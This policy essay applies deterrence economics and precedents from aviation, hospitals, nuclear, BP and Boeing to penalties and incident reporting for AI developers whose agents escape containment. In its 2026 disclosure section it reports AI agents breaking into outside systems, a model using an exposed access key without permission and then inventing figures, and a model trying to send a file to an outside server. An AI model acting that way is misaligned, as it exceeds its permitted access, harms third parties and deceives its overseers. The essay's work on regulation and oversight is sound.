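In 1997 freedom-of-information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. By 1998 it was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), an account by a director at the authority.

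In 2001, Denmark's parliament made flight safety reporting compulsory, required the authority to keep reports confidential, and barred prosecutors from using them against the people who filed them. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, breaching that confidentiality is an offence.

The authority soon received far more reports. According to Denmark's own account, ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), reports from flight operations rose by more than 75%. In 2002 the authority received 3,617 reports, of which about 870 concerned air traffic control. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, has said that its controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the law.

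Immunity may not explain the whole increase, because failing to report became illegal at the same time. Flight reports also started from an unusually low level. If they were still at half their 1996 level when the law changed, a 75% rise would have returned them to only about 88% of that level. Controllers' reports rose more than fiftyfold, which is harder to attribute to these other factors.

A rise in reports could mean that people are reporting more or that flying has become more dangerous. Danish private pilots were involved in 23 reported runway incursions (an aircraft on a runway without permission) in 2002, 52 in 2003, and 31, 18 and 9 in the following three years. The aviation authority had begun a safety campaign in autumn 2002 and interpreted the numbers as a gradual improvement. Private flying seems unlikely to have suddenly become twice as dangerous during a safety campaign, so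 much of the rise to 52 was probably due to better reporting. The later fall probably reflects real progress rather than less reporting, because the total number of reports stayed at around 3,700 a year.

The Netherlands provides a rough test in the opposite direction. In 2000, Dutch authorities prosecuted three air traffic controllers over a 1998 runway incursion at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Incident reports fell by about half in the following year, according to Sidney Dekker, and FlightGlobal treated the controllers' response as evidence that punishment teaches people to keep quiet. This is only one organisation in one year, but it matches the Danish experience of 1997.

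### Unreported errors in hospitals

Hospital researchers can check how much a reporting system misses by comparing its reports with patients' records. A 2012 report by the inspector general of the US health department did this for a sample of Medicare patients and found that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed those patients. A 2011 study led by the physician David Classen examined 795 records from three hospitals and found 393 harmful events, of which voluntary reports had captured four.

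Staff told the inspector general's office that they had failed to report harmful events mainly because they had not thought the events were reportable, not because they feared punishment. This was the reason in about 62% of all the harmful events. Immunity would have made little difference in those cases, but a clear list of reportable events might have helped. OpenAI's on-call staff may have had a similar problem with the alert of 27 June.

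Fewer reported errors can mean that people are less willing to report them. Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, compared eight hospital nursing units in 1996 and expected the best-led teams to make the fewest errors. Instead, those teams had higher recorded error rates. She concluded that their nurses were more willing to talk about mistakes, though eight units is a very small sample. A regulator that fined AI developers for each lapse they reported would risk fining the most candid developer the most.

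### Punishing the failure or punishing the silence

People who want less punishment argue that it makes people hide incidents, so nobody can learn from them. Denmark in 1997 and Schiphol in 2000 support the claim that punishment discourages reporting. There is also some evidence that work becomes more dangerous when people don't report problems. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* examines a US immigration programme that made Hispanic workers less willing to complain to safety regulators. Complaints fell and injuries rose, apparently because employers took less care once they expected fewer complaints.

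People who want more enforcement reply that leniency gives a company little reason to report a failure it expects nobody to discover. If a developer can avoid bad publicity, lawsuits and a pause in training by saying nothing, a promise to waive its fine may not persuade it to speak. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing, so Anthropic could probably have avoided discovery by staying silent.

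Penalties can also increase reporting when they punish the failure to report. In the late 1980s OSHA imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large plants for keeping poor records of injuries. The injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled, according to Levine's 2012 testimony to Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. Presumably this was largely because the plants kept better records, not because they had become twice as dangerous. Levine's team had used insurance claims for injured workers instead of companies' own logs to avoid mistaking better records for worse safety.

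The disagreement depends partly on what is being penalized. People are less likely to admit a mistake if they fear punishment for making it, and more likely to if they fear punishment for hiding it. Denmark used both effects by protecting people who reported and making it illegal not to. Australia's planned protection for AI developers that report on time would follow the same logic.

The argument for leniency is also stronger for individuals than for companies. A controller at Schiphol who faces a criminal record has an obvious reason to keep quiet. A company has lawyers to weigh the consequences of reporting against the chance of discovery, and it can raise that chance by letting employees talk to investigators. A duty to report has little effect if nobody looks for unreported incidents.

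### Responsive regulation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a way to combine leniency with punishment. A regulator normally starts with persuasion. If the company does not cooperate, the regulator moves up a pyramid of increasingly severe measures:

1. Persuasion
2. A warning letter
3. A civil penalty
4. A criminal penalty
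5. Suspension of the company's licence
6. Revocation of the licence

The regulator moves back down when the company starts to cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite based this partly on tit for tat, a strategy from game theory in which a player starts by cooperating, retaliates if the other side cheats, and forgives once the other side cooperates again. They thought persuasion would work better if everyone knew the regulator could close the business. Starting gently also saves the regulator's limited resources for companies that resist, and avoids antagonising managers who would have complied anyway.

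Nobody has tested the whole pyramid in a convincing experiment. Simpson and colleagues described their finding about combined measures as consistent with it, but their studies did not follow regulators as they escalated. The evidence is better on how inspectors should behave at the bottom of the pyramid. In a 1994 study of Australian nursing homes, Toni Makkai and Braithwaite found that compliance improved where inspectors disapproved of violations but treated staff with respect, and got worse where inspectors humiliated them.

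The approach suits violations that recur, because the regulator learns from each encounter whether to trust the company. It is much less suited to a failure that could be catastrophic the first time. Ayres and Braithwaite treated starting with persuasion as a presumption, so a regulator could start with stronger measures when the danger is great. For a test of hacking agents, the regulator could require proof of isolation before the first run and use persuasion only for paperwork lapses.

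In 2026, American states had few options between investigating a developer and suing it. California opened an investigation of OpenAI but had no licence it could suspend as a step short of suing. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Officials who can only investigate or sue will probably investigate for too long or sue too early.

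### What AI developers disclosed in 2026

Developers found most of the known incidents of 2026 themselves, but they did not always tell the public.

| Incident | Who found it | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face published first; OpenAI identified its agents as the source five days later |
| Anthropic's three cases from April to July | Anthropic | Anthropic, after OpenAI's news led it to search |
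| Gemini's break-ins in May | Google's contractor told it in late July | Google confirmed them in September |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | The Australian government, two weeks after OpenAI emailed it |
| Six cases of misbehaviour published in mid-September | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Agents' activity on US government websites | OpenAI | OpenAI, a few days before California's subpoena |
| More than 50 other losses of control (alleged) | OpenAI | California's lawsuit |
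| Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to send a file to a server in Beijing | Cohere, another developer, in a test | Cohere |

The six cases published in September are the best example of voluntary disclosure, because no victim, journalist or court is known to have forced it. In one case, a model used an exposed access key without permission and then invented the figures it had failed to find. Disclosure was still slow, since OpenAI discovered that case on 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, about 16 weeks before publication.

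OpenAI now promises to publish simple cases within six business days and cases needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. More complex cases can take longer, particularly if they involve other organisations. An attack on another organisation's computers, the kind of incident outsiders most need to hear about, would therefore have no fixed deadline.

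OpenAI discovered the activity on government websites through its own review, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. But California had already announced an investigation, so it is hard to say how voluntary the disclosure was. According to Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, OpenAI says it gives each affected organisation the facts and lets it decide whether to go public. Several asked for confidentiality. That is a fair reason not to name them, but OpenAI could still publish what its agent did and when.

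The largest gap is between the 27 losses of control that OpenAI had made public and the more than 80 that California says the company admitted to investigators. The state also claims that most of the intrusions OpenAI reported privately to affected organisations had not been publicised, according to Inc. Russia (2026). No court has tested whether both numbers are right and count the same kind of event. If they do, the public knew about a third of the cases at most.

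This evidence doesn't show whether pressure or leniency makes AI developers candid. Nearly all of the disclosures in the table came after Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, so there is almost no earlier record to compare them with. OpenAI may have become more open because it feared lawsuits or wanted credit for honesty before selling shares to the public, or because it had started searching its logs. The table also leaves out any incident that a developer found and has kept secret.

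A regulator could learn much more by choosing what to inspect by lottery, as California did. There are too few frontier developers to compare inspected companies with uninspected ones, but each runs thousands of tests. Inspectors could pick several hundred runs at random, check independent network records as well as the agents' own logs, and count the lapses the developer had not reported. Researchers used much the same method to discover how little hospitals' reporting systems captured.

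## How large should the penalty be?

Random inspections would also help a regulator estimate how many lapses go undetected, which it needs to know to set the right fine. Economists have a standard formula for calculating that fine, which works well when the cost of a failure is known but badly for a near miss or a catastrophe.

### Harm divided by the chance of punishment

Suppose a developer can save money by skipping a precaution that would prevent a lapse. Let g be the saving, H the harm the lapse would do to other people, p the probability that the authorities catch and punish the company, and F the fine. A company that cares only about money will skip the precaution if g is greater than the fine it expects to pay, p × F. Society is better off if the company skips it only when g is greater than H. The two conditions match when p × F = H, which gives

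F = H / p

*Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) traces this result to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789. *Deterrence and Damages*, a *Michigan Law Review* article, calls it the multiplier principle.

If the harm is $5 million and the chance of punishment is 25%, the fine should be $20 million. Suppose a precaution that would prevent the harm costs $3 million. With a $5 million fine, a company that skipped the precaution would pay $1.25 million on average, so it would save money by skipping it. A $20 million fine raises that average to $5 million, so the company would take the precaution. The $20 million should include any damages the company pays to victims.

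If the company has to pay only when it was careless, the exact amount matters less. Any fine above $12 million ($3 million divided by 0.25) makes the precaution worthwhile, and a much larger one does no harm if courts judge correctly, because a careful company then pays nothing. Polinsky and Shavell show that acquitting the guilty and punishing the innocent both weaken deterrence, since both narrow the gap between what careless and careful companies expect to pay. If courts wrongly cleared 20% of the careless companies they examined and wrongly punished 10% of the careful ones, the fine in the example would have to rise to about $28.6 million.

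Larger fines are a poor substitute for inspecting AI developers. Under the formula, a $50 million fine with a 10% chance of punishment deters as well as a $20 million fine with a 25% chance, and the state can employ fewer inspectors. But inspectors also discover how agents get out, and they let victims know that something has happened to them.

Nobody knows p for containment lapses. If California is right that OpenAI had made public only 27 of more than 80 losses of control, and the public record were the only way to catch the company, p would be at most about a third and the multiplier at least three. This estimate is very rough because the state has since learned of the other cases and has not yet won a penalty for any of them.

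### How large a discount for reporting

A company that reports its own lapse gives up its chance of escaping punishment. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) added the option to self-report to the standard model. If R is the reduced fine for companies that report, a company will report only if R is no more than p × F. In the example, R must be $5 million or less, a discount of at least 75%.

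This does not weaken deterrence, because a company that reports pays $5 million for certain and one that keeps quiet pays $5 million on average. Kaplow and Shavell point out that the state also saves the expense of finding the companies that report, and that those companies face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

The trouble is that a fine is rarely the only cost of coming forward. Let S be everything else a company loses when a lapse becomes known, such as customers and lawsuits. A company that reports bears S for certain, while a silent one bears it only if someone finds out. It will then report only if R + S is no more than p × (F + S), or

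R ≤ pF − (1 − p)S

If S is $4 million, the reduced fine can be at most $2 million. If S is $10 million, the limit is below zero, so the company would do better to stay silent even if the regulator waived the fine. Raising the chance of detection helps more than a waiver. At p = 0.5, the same company would report and pay a fine of up to $5 million.

A full waiver, like the NRC's for a company that finds and fixes its own problem, makes sense when S is large. When S is small, a full waiver leaves a company that expects to report everything with little to fear from a lapse. The model also assumes that the company knows what its agents did. Anthropic did not know about its January case until August, so no discount could have led it to report the case sooner. A regulator could address this by setting a higher penalty for a lapse that a routine search of the logs would have found.

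### Near misses and harm no company can pay for

A near miss causes no harm, so a fine tied to actual harm would be zero. Polinsky and Shavell propose penalising the dangerous act instead. In their example, a firm stores chemicals in a substandard tank that has a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of harm. The state can give the firm the right incentive by making it expect to pay either $10 million if the tank ruptures or $1 million for using the tank, whether or not it ruptures.

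For a lapse in containment, the probability of harm is unknown. Suppose agents escape and somebody stops them before they enter any outside system. If they had a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, the expected harm was $10 million, and with p at 25% the fine should be $40 million. If the chance was 0.01%, the fine should be $400,000. No one has the data to choose between those two probabilities, and engineers could disagree in good faith by a factor of 100. A schedule of fixed amounts, like the NRC's severity levels, is cruder but lets companies know in advance what penalty they face.

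The other difficulty is that a company can't pay more than it owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, which Shavell covers in *Liability for Accidents*. A company worth $80 million loses at most $80 million, whether its mistake costs other people $100 million or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to take extra care over the larger disaster. Irregular, the testing contractor, has raised $80 million from investors. OpenAI could pay far more, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that it had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Penalties for dangerous acts help here too, because they are smaller than penalties for the disasters those acts might cause, so a company is more likely to be able to pay them.

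### The Price-Anderson Act

American nuclear law requires money to be available before an accident happens. In the 1950s insurers would not cover the worst reactor accident, and companies were unwilling to build reactors without cover. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which combines compulsory insurance with a cap on liability.

A large reactor site in the United States must carry $500 million of commercial insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors have to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, the two layers total roughly $16 billion. The owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised to consider how to compensate the remaining victims. After a serious release of radiation, owners also give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence.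 The industry has never needed the second layer. Claims and legal costs from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 came to about $71 million.

The second layer gives every owner a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants. The cap weakens that incentive for the worst accidents, because victims or taxpayers bear any cost above $16 billion. The 2011 Fukushima accident has cost Japan well over $100 billion. Critics therefore call the cap a subsidy. Its defenders reply that unlimited liability is worth little to victims once the operator is bankrupt.

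A similar pool for AI would be much smaller. If six frontier developers each promised $1 billion, victims could draw on $6 billion. The risks would also be harder to spread, because several developers might fail at once, as four did in tests run with Irregular. Insurers would have almost no record of past losses to help them set a price. Still, compulsory cover would force someone other than the developer to judge a test environment before the test started.

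### What gross negligence cost BP

Under the Clean Water Act, the main US law on water pollution, the maximum penalty for an oil spill depends on fault. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP owed a civil penalty even if it had been careful. The maximum was $1,100 a barrel, or $4,300 if the spill resulted from wilful misconduct or gross negligence (an extreme departure from ordinary care).

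In September 2014 a federal judge found that BP had acted with gross negligence and willful misconduct, partly because it misread a pressure test shortly before the explosion. He then had to decide how much oil had escaped. The government said about 4.2 million barrels and BP said 2.45 million, and the judge settled on 3.19 million.

| Basis | Rate per barrel | Total for 3.19 million barrels |
|---|---|---|
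| Maximum without gross negligence | $1,100 | $3.5 billion |
| Maximum with gross negligence | $4,300 | $13.7 billion |
| Penalty in the settlement | About $1,724 | $5.5 billion |

The finding on fault raised BP's maximum penalty by $10.2 billion. BP appealed, then settled with the federal government and five states for $20.8 billion, which a court approved in 2016. Most of the settlement went to restoring the coast and compensating governments. The rest included a penalty, payable over about 15 years, that was 40% of the maximum but still $2 billion more than BP could have owed without the finding.

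Under the standard formula, fault shouldn't have made this difference. Nobody can hide a spill of that size, so p was close to 1 and the right payment equaled the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that, for deterrence, courts should award extra damages only when the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. Calandrillo (2012) goes further and finds no good economic reason to require morally reprehensible conduct before awarding them.

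There are reasons to count fault anyway, besides the common belief that reckless companies deserve harsher penalties. Courts often undercount harm, particularly to people who never sue. Fault can also be a sign that p is low. A developer that ignores alerts will probably fail to notice some of its lapses, so the authorities will likely find a smaller share of them. A containment law could copy the two rates, but it would need a unit as easy to count as a barrel. The number of systems entered or hours at large would be easier to defend than the number of "violations" at issue in California's suit.

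### Boeing's criminal case

Boeing is a better test of whether large payments change a company, because prosecutors dealt with it twice after the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA over the plane's flight-control software, and agreed to drop the charge if the company complied with their agreement for three years. DW's *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle US criminal probe* (2021) gives the terms as $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' relatives and a penalty of $243.6 million, which was less than a tenth of the total.

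On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. The agreement had two days left to run, according to *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), a Volokh Conspiracy post by the families' lawyer. In May the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company then agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms of the plea.

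After the change of administration, prosecutors stopped asking for a guilty plea. They signed a new agreement on 29 May 2025, and O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Boeing Company*. Boeing agreed to pay a further $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million to the families, and to spend $455 million on its own compliance, safety and quality. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports that O'Connor wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but that he had no authority to refuse it. Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit the company, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

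The families lost their appeal on 31 March 2026. In May the same court refused to hear the case again (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Boeing therefore has no conviction. Its two criminal fines total $487.2 million, less than three days of its 2024 revenue.

A rough use of the formula suggests that the two agreements required Boeing to pay too little. American transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million when they assess safety rules, which puts the loss of 346 lives at $4.5 billion. Under the agreements, Boeing's payments to outsiders come to about $3.2 billion, more than half of it to airlines. But the comparison leaves out the families' private settlements and the plane's nearly two-year grounding, which cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. Like the reactor shutdown at Davis-Besse, the grounding cost the company far more than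 any fine.

### A limit on output

After the door plug failed, the FAA also limited Boeing's 737 MAX production to 38 planes a month. It announced that it would approve no expansion until it was satisfied that Boeing had resolved its quality problems (FAA, 2024). The limit rose to 42 in October 2025, and in May 2026 the FAA supported an increase to 47 after extensive inspections of the production lines, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*.

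The cap took no money from Boeing directly, but The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* describes faster production as crucial for paying down the company's debt. If each plane brings in an assumed $50 million, building four more a month adds $200 million in monthly revenue. By comparison, the FAA proposed a fine of $3.1 million in September 2025 for violations that included the door-plug case. The cap cost Boeing less for much of 2024, when the company was building fewer than 38 planes a month anyway, partly because of a strike.

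Unlike a fine, the cap slowed production while the factory's problems remained, and Boeing could get it lifted only by satisfying an inspector. An AI regulator could similarly limit how many hacking agents a developer runs at once without safeguards. After a lapse, the regulator could cut the number from tens of thousands, as in OpenAI's July tests, to a few hundred, then raise it in steps as the developer showed that its barriers held.

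### AI fines and revenue

The latest revenue figures make the American maximum penalties look even smaller than they did when the states set them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's figure to an unnamed person familiar with the matter and puts Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter at about $17 billion, though the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives a more recent annualized figure for OpenAI.

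| Revenue per year | Time to take in $1 million | 3% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (round figure for comparison) | 26 minutes | $600 million |
| $40 billion (OpenAI, third quarter × 4) | 13 minutes | $1.2 billion |
| $50 billion (OpenAI's pace at the end of November) | 11 minutes | $1.5 billion |
| $68 billion (Anthropic, third quarter × 4) | 8 minutes | $2 billion |

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and 3% of worldwide turnover in the European Union. The EU uses turnover from the previous financial year, so the maximum lags behind a fast-growing company's current turnover.

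In the standard model, the right penalty doesn't depend on a company's revenue. A developer that expects to pay $5 million for a lapse should spend up to $5 million to prevent it, whether it earns $1 billion a year or $50 billion. The better criticism of California's maximum is that it is small compared with the harm. If the chance of punishment is 25%, a $1 million fine has an expected value of $250,000, which matches a harm of that size. The property damage in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion.

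Revenue matters more if the company's gain from a violation doesn't benefit society. Polinsky and Shavell count that gain as a social benefit, but accept that penalties should be higher if it isn't one. A developer that rushes a test gains partly by getting ahead of its rivals, and that part of the gain is mostly their loss. To deter rushing, the expected fine has to exceed the developer's gain. If a two-week delay would cost a company a lead worth $50 million, and the chance of being fined is 25%, the fine must be more than $200 million. The value of a lead probably grows with revenue, so it is reasonable to set the fine as a percentage of revenue.

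### Fines, suspensions, monitors and court orders

A fine wastes little because it only moves money. Polinsky and Shavell therefore argue that a state should fine people as heavily as it can before it imprisons anyone, since prison is a burden on everybody. Suspension is also wasteful, because computers sit idle and useful research waits. On this reasoning, a regulator should rely on fines for ordinary lapses that cause measurable harm.

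The case for suspension is much stronger for tests of hacking agents. A regulator can stop a test without knowing H, and suspension works even if the possible harm is more than the company could ever pay. It also works on managers who treat a fine as an expense. OpenAI lost about $118 million a day in the third quarter, so a $600 million fine would equal about five days of losses that investors were already covering.

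In November 2012 the US Environmental Protection Agency barred BP from new federal contracts, which also kept it from getting new drilling leases in the Gulf. BP sued to end the ban. It lasted until March 2014, when the company accepted an independent auditor and five years of conditions on safety and ethics. The agency could offer to lift the ban in return for those changes, whereas it would have had nothing to offer once BP had paid a fine.

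An outside monitor watches a company after a settlement and reports to the prosecutor or the court. This raises p, the chance of punishment. If monitoring raised it from 25% to 50%, the fine in the first example could fall from $20 million to $10 million. According to PubKGroup, prosecutors did not require a monitor at Boeing in 2021 because they attributed the concealment to particular individuals and did not think it was pervasive. Three years later, they found that Boeing had broken the agreement. A monitor might have caught that sooner, but one hired to prevent fraud might never have checked a factory for missing bolts. A monitor at an AI developer would need a mandate that covers the test environments and access that the developer could not restrict.

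Court-ordered changes are the most direct remedy, since a judge can require the missing precaution. They work well for a known flaw, such as tests that nobody watches live, but less well for flaws that emerge later, because an order has to be specific and developers replace their test systems within months. A monitor who could ask the judge to change the order would help keep it current.

### The less careful competitor

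The usual objection to suspension is that a less careful rival may gain, which is similar to Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause pledge. A long ban on the only company that searched its logs and admitted the failure could leave the public worse off. The objection is strongest when the rival is in a country where the regulator has no power.

Aviation regulators faced a milder version of this problem when the FAA capped Boeing's production, which helped Boeing's main competitor, Airbus. The FAA could comfortably accept that because Airbus also needs certificates to sell its planes, so lost sales went to a company under similar rules. AI developers have no common set of rules yet, so a state that suspends one of them should be ready to inspect the others.

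Even so, any developer can claim that its rivals are worse, and a regulator that accepted this objection would never stop anyone. The claim also needs evidence, and the company facing suspension is the one whose barriers are known to have failed. A narrow suspension would set the developer back less than the objection assumes, because a developer that can't run hacking tests can still sell its existing models. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, when it paused training twice. This is weak reassurance, since a pause affects future models more than current sales, and EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was flat from the end of September to the end of November.

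The threat of suspension also affects companies that are never suspended. If every developer knows that a serious lapse will stop its tests until an outsider has checked the repairs, each has a competitive reason to invest in containment, because careful developers gain when their rivals are suspended.
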